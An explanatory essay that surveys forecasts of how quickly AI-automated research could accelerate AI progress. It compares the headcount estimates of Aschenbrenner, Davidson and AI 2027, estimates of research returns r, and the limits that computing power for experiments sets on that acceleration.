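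Kaplan and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how many copies of a model a company could run on the chips that trained it. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and running it takes about two. The computing needed to train a model on a trillion tokens could therefore generate about three trillion. If the training took three months, the same chips could produce 33 billion tokens a day. If a researcher's working day takes 500,000 tokens, the figure Chan and colleagues used, this would be enough for about 65,000 researchers. The real number would be lower, because chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training.

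All 65,000 would be using the chips that the company needs for its next experiments. Karnofsky's forecasts relied on estimates of the computing needed to train such a system. His definition of PASTA covers only the human activities in research, so a system could meet it and still have to wait for training runs, telescopes or clinical trials. The definition alone therefore doesn't determine how much such a system would speed up science.

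In *Weak point in "most important century": full automation* (2021), Karnofsky named a different problem as the weakest point of the series: the assumption that AI would automate the whole process. If the copies could do everything except set up laboratory equipment, for instance, 65,000 of them could run only as many experiments as the human technicians could prepare.

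## Millions of automated researchers in the scenarios of 2023–2025

Karnofsky's colleague Tom Davidson built a model that starts when AI can do only some of the work. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. "Readily" meant that companies could profitably switch to AI within a year and that the world had enough computing power to replace everyone doing those tasks.

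### Automation one task at a time

Davidson measured progress in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach some level of ability, effective compute doubles. *AI Futures Model* (2025) places his work in a line of forecasts that began with Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI by 2010. Davidson's model also accounts for partly capable AI helping with its own development.

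He guessed that training AI to do all the tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do 20% of them. The evidence was thin, and he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. One piece of evidence was a comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-3, whose training run was about 300 times as large. From this he guessed that two more increases of that size might be enough.

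If people did all the work, Davidson expected effective compute to grow about threefold a year, which would close the gap in eight years. In a more detailed version of the model, with more sources of delay, closing the gap took 12 years without help from AI and 5 years with it. He then ran 10,000 simulations with varying assumptions. The median was about three years, and the middle 80% of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

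Partial automation helps in two ways. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in a research project. People can spend all their time on the other half, so the work gets done twice as fast. The company can also run far more AIs than it had people, and extra effort on the automated half makes up for some of the shortage on the human half. In a simple version of the model, automating a fraction x of the tasks multiplies the research done each year by somewhere between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³:

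| Share of tasks automated | At least | At most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

The last column assumes unlimited AI labour. The power of three comes from Davidson's guess about how well that labour can make up for scarce human work.

Both formulas give infinity at full automation, so some other limit has to apply. In the full model, part of research needs equipment that neither people nor AIs can replace, which for software research is computing power for experiments. Even unlimited researchers could then speed up progress only to a certain point, but Davidson had little evidence of where that point was. For hardware research, his "wild guess" was that unlimited AI researchers with no extra equipment would make progress about 100 times faster.

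He expected no shortage of researchers. His best guesses implied that the world could run about ten trillion human-level AIs by the time it had trained the first one, compared with the tens of thousands of people then working on advanced AI software. The number is so large because he gave a high estimate of the computation needed for training, 10³⁶ calculations with the algorithms of 2020. Chips that could finish that training in four months could also run ten trillion copies of an AI that needed 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In his model, at most about a fifth of the world's computing power goes to AIs working on software.

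Davidson thought AI would probably take less than a year to go from human level to far beyond people at nearly everything. Software efficiency was doubling about once a year, and he expected the first doubling after human-level AI to take a month or less. He accepted that expensive experiments or long training runs might slow this down, but still expected the whole transition to take less than a year.

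In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a shorter account of the work, he distinguished what AI could do from what people would let it do. He guessed that AI would go from being able to do 20% of economic tasks to all of them in about three years, but that companies would take about ten years to use it for nearly all of them. He expected AI labs to automate their own work much faster, because they understand it, face fewer regulations and have plenty of code to train on.

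### Aschenbrenner's hundred million

The best-known headcount comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of a series of essays he published in June 2024, has the calculation in a footnote:

1. By 2027, fleets of AI chips will have the power of tens of millions of A100s, an Nvidia chip that costs about $1 an hour to use.
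2. A dollar buys about 33,000 tokens from GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, so the chips could produce about a trillion tokens an hour.
3. A person thinks at roughly 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour.
4. The chips could therefore do the thinking of almost 200 million people working day and night.
5. Setting aside half the chips for experiments leaves about 100 million.

This assumes that a model as good as an expert researcher would cost no more per token than GPT-4 Turbo. Aschenbrenner pointed out that GPT-4 already cost less to use than GPT-3 had at its release.

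He also thought a company could run fewer copies at higher speed. By one estimate, it could replace 125 copies with one running 25 times faster, which he took to mean a million researchers at about 100 times human speed. He seems to have counted some of the speed twice. If each copy already thinks five times faster than a person, 100 million people's worth of thinking needs only 20 million copies, and replacing every 125 of them with one leaves about 160,000. The error matters little to his conclusion, because he expected the researchers to find a further 10-fold or 100-fold speedup almost immediately.

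A leading lab had a few hundred researchers at the time, so the new workforce would do roughly a million times as much research. Aschenbrenner expected progress to be only about ten times faster, so that a decade of algorithmic advances would take a year. Algorithms had been getting about three times more efficient each year, so a decade of advances would make them 100,000 times more efficient. If every tenfold increase in effort sped up progress by the same factor, that factor would be about 1.5.

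### His replies to the objections

Aschenbrenner thought the most important obstacle was the shortage of computing power for experiments, but he argued that automated researchers could use it at least ten times as efficiently. They could check every experiment for bugs before running it. Colleagues at AI labs agreed that avoiding mistakes and low-value experiments would reduce the computing needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. Automated researchers could also learn to predict results. An intern at a leading lab had told him that a senior researcher kept turning down proposed experiments because he already knew how they would come out.

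He expected them to rely mainly on small trials. He calculated that within about four years, a lab's training cluster could run 100,000 experiments a year on the scale of GPT-4. Using the whole cluster this way would leave no capacity for training the next model. Each trial would also be 100,000 times smaller than the largest run the cluster could manage, and small trials can mislead, as they had before the Chinchilla correction.

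Aschenbrenner thought the most compelling objection came from a friend, James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the labs produce most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury thought this was because the academics don't have enough chips. Aschenbrenner answered that most of them had been working on other subjects and didn't know what the labs knew. He added that Google DeepMind was rumoured to have far more computing power for experiments than OpenAI, yet wasn't far ahead. Academics lack both chips and inside knowledge, so comparing them with the labs doesn't show which shortage matters more. The DeepMind comparison is more informative because both companies have the knowledge, but it rests on a rumour.

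Aschenbrenner expected tasks that resist automation to cause a delay of a couple of years. He thought AI that could nearly replace an engineer might speed up progress by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027. AI that did more than 90% of a researcher's job might triple the pace a year later, and full automation would bring the tenfold speedup in 2028 or 2029. His threefold estimate is much lower than the result of Davidson's simple formula, which gives at least a tenfold increase at 90% automation. But the formula measures the amount of research work done, while Aschenbrenner was estimating progress, which also depends on experiments.

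Aschenbrenner addressed the growing difficulty of finding new ideas by comparing two growth rates. Algorithms had become about 100 times more efficient in four years, while the number of people doing relevant work at a leading lab had grown perhaps tenfold. If software that is 100 times more efficient lets a lab run 100 times as many automated researchers, and the next 100-fold gain needs only ten times as many, progress keeps accelerating. This amounts to returns to research, r, of about 2. However, labs' computing power also grew enormously over those four years, so the added researchers account for only part of the gain, and later estimates of r are mostly lower. Aschenbrenner also argued that even if progress did not sustain itself, a sudden million-fold increase in research effort would produce a large burst of progress before it faded.

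Another problem was that training runs take months. He suggested doing only a few of them during the year, or giving up a tenfold gain in efficiency to finish a run in days. Fewer, larger runs would make each new model a much bigger jump from the last, which he found "kind of scary".

### Amodei on what intelligence needs

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave this kind of workforce its most popular name, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described millions of copies of a model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei then asked what would hold them back, and listed five things:

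- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and even software takes time to respond.
- Some questions need data that nobody has collected, and more intelligence can't replace it.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a superb mind can predict them only slightly better than people do.
- Laws, habits and people's unwillingness to change can block a technology that works.
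- Physical laws set limits that nobody can get around.

Kelly had made the first two points against "thinkism" in 2008, but Amodei also estimated how much they would matter. He thought intelligence would gradually find ways around many of the obstacles, for example by inventing faster experiments. He predicted 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. Aschenbrenner expected the same tenfold speedup in AI research, where experiments are much faster.

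The essay is mainly about the benefits of AI for health, poverty and government, and does not work out how AI would speed up AI research. The AI copies it describes run on the chips that trained the model, but it leaves open how many chips their experiments would need.

### AI 2027: 900 times the labour, 25 times the pace

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. By mid-2027, AI has made OpenBrain's research ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the reasoning behind the later stages in *Takeoff Forecast*. They estimated how long people alone would take to get from one milestone to the next with no extra computing power for training, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

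| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Pace of software progress, compared with people alone | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Superintelligence in every field | December 2027 | 2,000 times | – |

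The times in the last column add up to more than a century, and the forecast compresses them into about a year.

At the first three milestones, 5% of the company's computing power is enough to run 30 AI agents for every human researcher, each working 30 times as fast as the best person. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated that in 2027 OpenBrain could run about 200,000 copies of its model this way, equal to 50,000 top researchers working at 30 times human speed. In the scenario's text, as quoted in *When Decades Become Days*, 400,000 copies are running by November.

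The superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster but research only 5 times faster, because experiments still take time and people still decide which ones to run.

For the superhuman researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland began with a company whose staff all work 30 times faster on the same chips. Each person then has a thirtieth as much computing power for every hour of their own time. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median guess was that having a tenth of the computing power would cut their pace to 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because frontier research needs more computing, and extended it to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is about 7. They then adjusted for the other differences:

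| Change | Effect on the pace of progress |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone works 30 times faster | 7 times faster |
| The company has 30 times as many researchers | A further 3 times |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | A further 2.5 times |
| The copies share the same blind spots | Reduced by about half |
| All together | About 26 times faster |

Not counting any change in quality, 900 times as much labour makes progress about 21 times faster. The extra copies contribute less than half as much as the extra speed.

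Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged that the numbers are guesses. They also tried listing every way the researchers could speed things up and multiplying the effects. This gave 417, which they rejected because it "feels too high". A third method started from Forethought's survey of five people from AI companies and gave 24. The agreement between 24 and 26 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods use the same factor of 2.5 for quality, which came from asking eight friends.

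The multiplier also covers only software. Alexander noted in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that about half of recent AI progress had come from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power. If algorithms improve ten times faster while computing power stays the same, AI as a whole improves about five times faster.

### Taste beyond the human range

Between the second milestone and the last, the multiplier rises from 25 to 2,000, although the definitions don't require more copies or faster ones. The increase comes from better thinking, especially research taste. In the survey of friends, the median answer was that a company would progress 3.25 times faster if everyone had the taste of its best researcher instead of its median one. The superintelligent researcher is two such steps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied 25 by 10.

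They saw no sign that the best people are near any limit, and guessed that choosing experiments better could eventually make research at least 1,000 times more productive. This is a large extrapolation, because nobody has observed taste beyond the human range. Even a researcher with perfect taste would have to run the experiments whose results nobody could predict.

The fast ending depends on the multiplier rising above 25. If it stayed at 25, the last two steps would take about four and a half years instead of five or six months. Three professional forecasters whom the project consulted gave a combined estimate of one year for the first of these steps, compared with about four months from Kokotajlo and Lifland. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and released a new model.

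*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* refers to the rule in computing that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the rule assumes the job stays the same. If running experiments takes half of a researcher's time and AI can't shorten it, AI can still make research at least three times faster by choosing experiments that are each worth three times as much. This is correct, but it means the largest speedups depend almost entirely on research taste, the ability to choose valuable experiments.

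### Lambert's objections

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, thought speedups on this scale were very unlikely. In *State of play of AI progress*, he argued that AI research involves looking through a lot of data, building intuitions and occasionally betting a large run on a hunch, whereas AI systems were getting better at a different skill, doing tasks with a clear score. In Tülu 3, one of his own projects, a small artificial dataset for teaching a model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics. His team found this by luck, and he doubted that anyone could have reached it by steadily improving a score.

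A commenter who expects a software intelligence explosion replied that *AI 2027* already accounts for much of this. In its forecast, automating coding alone brings only a fivefold speedup, which the commenter thought should be closer to threefold. The 25-fold speedup requires AI that also matches the best people at the messy parts, and the forecast assumes that reaching that level would take several years of human work without AI help.

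So the disagreement is mostly about how hard it is for AI to acquire taste. Lambert wrote in 2025, and some evidence since then counts against him. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems can be better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work.

Lambert also objected that labs are too short of chips to give billions of dollars' worth to AI researchers. The commenter replied that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 40 each year, so AI researchers who sped up this decline would save more computing than they used. That argument holds once the researchers are producing results quickly. Before then, a lab would have to take chips away from customers and from improvements it already knows how to make, so Lambert's objection is a good reason to expect labs to start cautiously.

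### The same tokens, very different headcounts

The headcounts in these scenarios look as if they describe companies of completely different sizes. In fact most of the difference comes from how many tokens a day of research is supposed to take. This table puts Chan and colleagues' 20 million researchers and the other two estimates in the same terms:

| Estimate | Tokens a day for researchers | Tokens per eight-hour day of research | Working days of research done each day |
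| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Situational Awareness | 12 trillion | 48,000 | 250 million |
| Chan and colleagues | 10 trillion | 500,000 | 20 million |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | 7 trillion | 1.5 million | 4.5 million |

The supply of tokens differs by less than a factor of two, but the amount of research differs by a factor of more than 50. Aschenbrenner based his figure on the speed of a person's inner monologue. Chan and colleagues used the output of models working on research tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that about four copies of the model do the work of one very fast top researcher.

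A token count doesn't measure the quality of the work, and the 20 million figure assumes that an expert-level system would need no more compute than today's models. If such a system had to be ten times larger, or use ten times as many tokens on each problem, the workforce would shrink to 2 million.

*AI 2027* divides about 40% of the company's computing power between its researchers, who get 5%, and their experiments, which get 35%.

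Kokotajlo and Lifland's guesses allow a rough check of that split. They guess that 30 times as many researchers would make progress 3 times faster, and that a tenth of the computing power for experiments would slow it to 40% of its original speed. If progress changes smoothly between these points, the best split of the 40% of the company's chips shared by researchers and experiments is about 18% for researchers and 22% for experiments. The company would then have more than three times as many researchers as in the scenario, but its progress would be only about a quarter faster.

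## Whether more AI researchers outpace harder problems, 2024–2026

An automated workforce grows as AI software improves, but improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups used records of past progress to try to work out which effect is stronger. The multipliers in *AI 2027*, by contrast, had come mostly from polls and intuition.

### The standard model

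Most of them started from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy. Chan and colleagues write it this way for AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software. If this year's algorithms need a third of the computing that last year's needed for the same result, A has tripled.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
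- E is research effort, such as the number of researchers at work.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

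Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of software:

(dA/dt)/A = E^λ / A^β

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, more efficient software lets the same chips run proportionally more researchers. Then E = kA for some constant k, and the equation becomes

(dA/dt)/A = k^λ A^(λ−β)

As software improves, growth speeds up if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1 and slows down if they are below 1. Shulman's 2008 equation has the same threshold but does not account for duplicated work.

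In a March 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrated the threshold with imaginary AIs that each write one research paper a month. After enough papers, the AIs become twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many of them.

| Doubling of efficiency | AIs at work | Papers needed if r is about 0.6 | Time taken | Papers needed if r is about 1.7 | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
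| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. With the lower r, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, more than a doubled workforce can make up for. With the higher r, it takes only 1.5 times as many, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

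Progress can still be fast for a while when r is below 1. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about 30-fold in ten months before progress becomes very slow. Eth and Davidson suggest the first doubling would take a month or two, because the first automated researchers would greatly outnumber human ones.

### Estimating r from past progress

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research. If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if software doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, r is 2. The two growth rates are hard to measure.

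In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compared statistical methods for estimating r and tried them on several kinds of software, including Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved since 2013. Chess has unusually good data on progress because anyone can check how much less computing each new version needs to play equally well. They estimated r for chess at 0.83.

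Measuring the effort behind that progress is much harder. A researcher could count only the few people who work on the best chess programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows much faster, which makes r look smaller. A count of chess programmers also leaves out the people who developed neural networks, even though Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020 when its developers added one.

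Erdil and colleagues often found that no measure of effort explained the record significantly better than assuming λ = 0, which would mean that research effort makes no difference. Hardly anyone believes that, so the finding mainly shows how little we can learn about λ from the data.

A year later, Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made estimates for three areas of AI. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared its growth with estimates of how quickly training had become more efficient. Their central estimates were all between about 1.2 and 1.9.

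| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI, reported by Forethought |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |

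The ranges cover 90% of the probability, except for chess, where Tadepalli worked out a 95% interval from the published margin of error. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Language models are the most relevant field, but counting papers is a poor way to measure the effort behind them. For example, they use residual connections, which came largely from image recognition, so a count of language papers misses the work that produced that technique.

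The data on progress are weak too. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled every 9 months between 2012 and 2022, while OpenAI had found a doubling time of 16 months for 2012 to 2019. With OpenAI's figure and the same growth in effort, Epoch AI's estimate of r would fall from 1.4 to about 0.8.

### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's results to work out how quickly progress might accelerate after full automation. Averaged across the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. The calculation then goes as follows:

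1. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of software multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
3. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency.
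5. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

By then, software would be about 500 times better than at the start. If the series continued, infinitely many more doublings would fit into the next two months. Chan and colleagues don't believe in that infinity, just as Solomonoff didn't believe in his. They note that economists have tested such models only against growth of a few percent a year.

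A λ of 1.40 is also hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never got in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic, but hope that the ratio r is more reliable than λ or β separately. Even if it is, how fast progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, which shrinks if both are smaller, even when r stays the same. The table shows what happens if λ is half as large and the first doubling still takes 4.5 months.

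| r | Time until progress is ten times faster if λ = 1.4 | If λ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 27 months | 52 months |
| 1.39 | 17 months | 32 months |
| 1.9 | 11 months | 20 months |

The starting pace, by contrast, is probably too slow. Starting with a doubling time of 4.5 months assumes that replacing a few thousand people with millions of automated researchers brings no immediate speedup. If the first doubling took one month instead, with Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β, progress would reach ten times today's pace in about ten weeks.

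Under the equation, infinitely many researchers would also make progress infinitely fast. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes, since they would still have to wait for experiments. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version of the equation with a ceiling on parallel work.

### How much of the progress came from chips

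These estimates share a weakness with Aschenbrenner's, because AI companies were buying many more chips while they hired more researchers. If the extra chips caused much of the progress, adding researchers without adding chips will achieve less than the estimates imply.

Ho and Whitfill tried to separate the two in a second estimate, which avoids counting papers. It covers OpenAI from late 2022, when the company released ChatGPT:

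| Quantity | Growth each year | As a continuous rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency of training software | 3 times | 1.1 |
| Staff | 2.3 times | 0.85 |
| Spending on computing power | 3.7 times | 1.3 |

If staff accounted for all research effort, r would be 1.1 divided by 0.85, or about 1.3. But Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing power. They assume that computing power contributes to research effort in proportion to its share of spending, as economists expect in a competitive market. Giving it two-thirds of the weight raises the growth of research effort to about 1.15 and lowers r to 0.96.

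That figure still describes a company that doubles its researchers and its chips together. For a software intelligence explosion, with its fixed stock of chips, Ho and Whitfill consider a simple case in which research effort is

E = K^(2/3) L^(1/3)

where K is experimental compute and L is labour. Doubling L alone then raises E by only 26%, and r has to fall by a factor of three. The OpenAI estimate drops to about 0.3, and the estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63. All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates end up below 1.

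This is a serious problem for the optimistic estimates, but the size of the correction depends on the two-thirds figure. If a lab cut to a tenth of its computing power would instead work at 40% of its pace, the exponent for computing power is only 0.4. This example also assumes that software improves 3.5-fold a year, hardware grows fourfold, and the growing staff gets 1.6 times as much done each year as the year before, after allowing for duplicated work and less experienced recruits. Then r is 1.5 for people and chips together, and 0.9 when the number of chips is fixed. If software improves fourfold a year, r with fixed chips is almost exactly 1.

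Differences this small are well within the uncertainty about how fast software improves. The formula also assumes that extra thinking always makes up for some of the missing computing power. Other models of substitution give much better or much worse results.

### Algorithms that need more chips to pay off

Growing computing power may have inflated estimates of software progress in another way. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had made language models more efficient (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). An earlier study had estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

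They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much computing each version needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than half the computing, and all those tested together reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten. From other published work, they estimated that the improvements they had not tested were worth less than another factor of ten. For small models, they could therefore explain a gain of less than 100-fold.

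Most of the missing gain seems to come from the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network. The Transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing. In the experiments, it was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. When Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the large models of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The Transformer contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and training text a factor of 3.7, and everything else over eleven years a factor of only about 2.6.

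The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, so the figures for large models are extrapolated from much smaller ones. But if they are roughly right, much of what looked like steady progress in algorithms was the Transformer, invented in 2017, becoming more valuable as companies bought more chips. Its value would stop growing if the number of chips stopped rising.

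A company with a fixed stock of chips could still benefit from a new invention as important as the Transformer, and it would immediately get the full gain for its existing scale. So these results don't rule out large software improvements without more hardware. They suggest that the large gains come from a few rare discoveries. Nobody knows how much more often a larger workforce would make one, and an equation that assumes smooth progress predicts this poorly.

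### Gains that the estimates miss

Several omissions could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates measure the computing needed to train a model and leave out later improvements, such as fine-tuning and software that lets the model use tools. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often helped on particular tasks as much as a fivefold increase in training compute.

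The estimates also count better researchers as if they were more researchers. E is exactly proportional to A if software progress lets each copy run on less compute. If it makes each copy more capable, the model needs an assumption about how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume a proportional relationship but describe this as potentially questionable. If, as Tadepalli argues, no number of weak researchers can match a brilliant one, gains in capability matter more than the model allows. But Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence may have grown much more slowly than training efficiency, which would lower r.

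They also think leaving out universities makes r too low. Academic research probably grew more slowly than research in companies. Including it would lower the growth rate of research effort, so the same progress in software would imply a higher r.

Eth and Davidson raised their best guess for r to between 1 and 4 to account for fine-tuning, faster thinking and greater capability, then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed number of chips. These adjustments are mostly judgement, and the final range includes values well below 1 and above it.

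Whatever its value today, r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches the limits of what the hardware can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect the first automated researchers to be close to those limits. They point out that training these systems will probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests a lot of room for improvement.

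### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli's October 2026 model separates software progress into capability and efficiency instead of measuring it all with one number. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks for a given amount of computing. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

In the model, AI can improve by learning more tasks or by needing less computing power to run, and the slower kind of progress eventually limits the overall pace of research. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks in a research project. If it comes to need only a thousandth of the computing power but can't learn the remaining tasks, the company still has to wait for people to do them. If it learns the remaining tasks but needs as much computing power as before, the same chips have to cover more work, and the automated workforce doesn't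 grow.

Tadepalli gives each kind its own version of r. For efficiency, this is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Since 2023, the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software.

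From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. That puts the returns for capability at 3.45, well above the threshold. The estimate assumes that a task's length is a good guide to whether AI can do it. It also assumes that the pattern continues for projects lasting weeks or months, although none of the tasks used took people more than 18.5 hours.

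Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with varying inputs. An explosion occurred in the 49% of simulations where both capability and efficiency improved fast enough. Capability did so in 85% and efficiency in 56%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion in the real world. A share near half is unsurprising, because the central estimate for efficiency is almost exactly at the threshold.

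Efficiency was the slower of the two in 80% of the simulations. How fast AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance affects the outcome more than all the other inputs combined, and sources disagree about it most. Tadepalli's figure of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. The falling price of using open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, gives 1.17, while the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale give only 0.09. Using the price data alone would raise the returns for efficiency to about 1.4, and using only the scale-independent gains would lower them to 0.1.

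In Tadepalli's model, AI never does every task, so the model doesn't describe what would happen after full automation. AI that chooses experiments better than any person is treated as another gain in efficiency, although the fastest stages of *AI 2027* relied heavily on such research taste. The model also includes only the chips that run the automated researchers, not those needed for experiments, so some of the 49% could be cases in which a real lab would have plenty of capable, cheap researchers but too few chips to test their ideas.

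## Whether computing power for experiments sets the limit, 2025–2026

When Ho and Whitfill allowed for a fixed number of chips, all their central estimates of r fell below 1. But their correction relied on one assumption about how far extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, and other assumptions lead to very different results.

### The substitution formula

Economists often combine two inputs with a formula that keeps σ, the elasticity of substitution, constant. For an AI lab it is

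E = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- E is research effort.
- K is experimental compute.
- L is cognitive labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
- γ (gamma) is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1.

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes E = K^γ L^(1−γ), which is the version Ho and Whitfill used, with γ at two-thirds.

Suppose compute and labour have equal weights and K, L and E all start at 1. The lab then adds automated researchers but no chips for experiments.

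| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |

If σ is 0.5, the first hundredfold increase in labour achieves almost all the gain that labour can provide, and adding more researchers after that has little effect. If σ is 2, the same increase makes research effort 30 times greater. Even if labour could replace compute perfectly, research effort would be about 50 times greater, not 100, because half of the original effort came from compute. For research effort to grow in strict proportion to labour, as the classic versions of the scenario assume, compute must therefore also have almost no weight.

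The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. At σ = 0.5, unlimited labour doubles research effort if that weight is one-half, but raises it by only 50% if it is two-thirds.

### Two answers from the same data

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ for AI labs in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

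Nobody outside the labs can see how much research each combination of chips and people produces, so they looked at what the labs bought. Over the decade, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If chips can replace people, a lab that wants to keep its costs down will respond by buying far more chips per employee. If every researcher needs a fixed amount of computing, it won't. For a lab that minimises its costs, the formula gives

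ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + a constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of computing. When computing halves in price relative to wages, compute per employee rises by 41% if σ is 0.5 and doubles if σ is 1.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means that compute per employee rose sixfold each time the relative price of compute halved. On this evidence, researchers' labor and compute are good substitutes.

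They then considered the possibility that experiments have to grow along with the models, so that a lab needs trials close to the size of its main training runs. They replaced K in the formula with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can afford:

N = xK/T

T is the computing power used to train the lab's main models. The factor x measures how well researchers can learn from smaller trials. If a trial at one-thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-sized one, x is 1,000.

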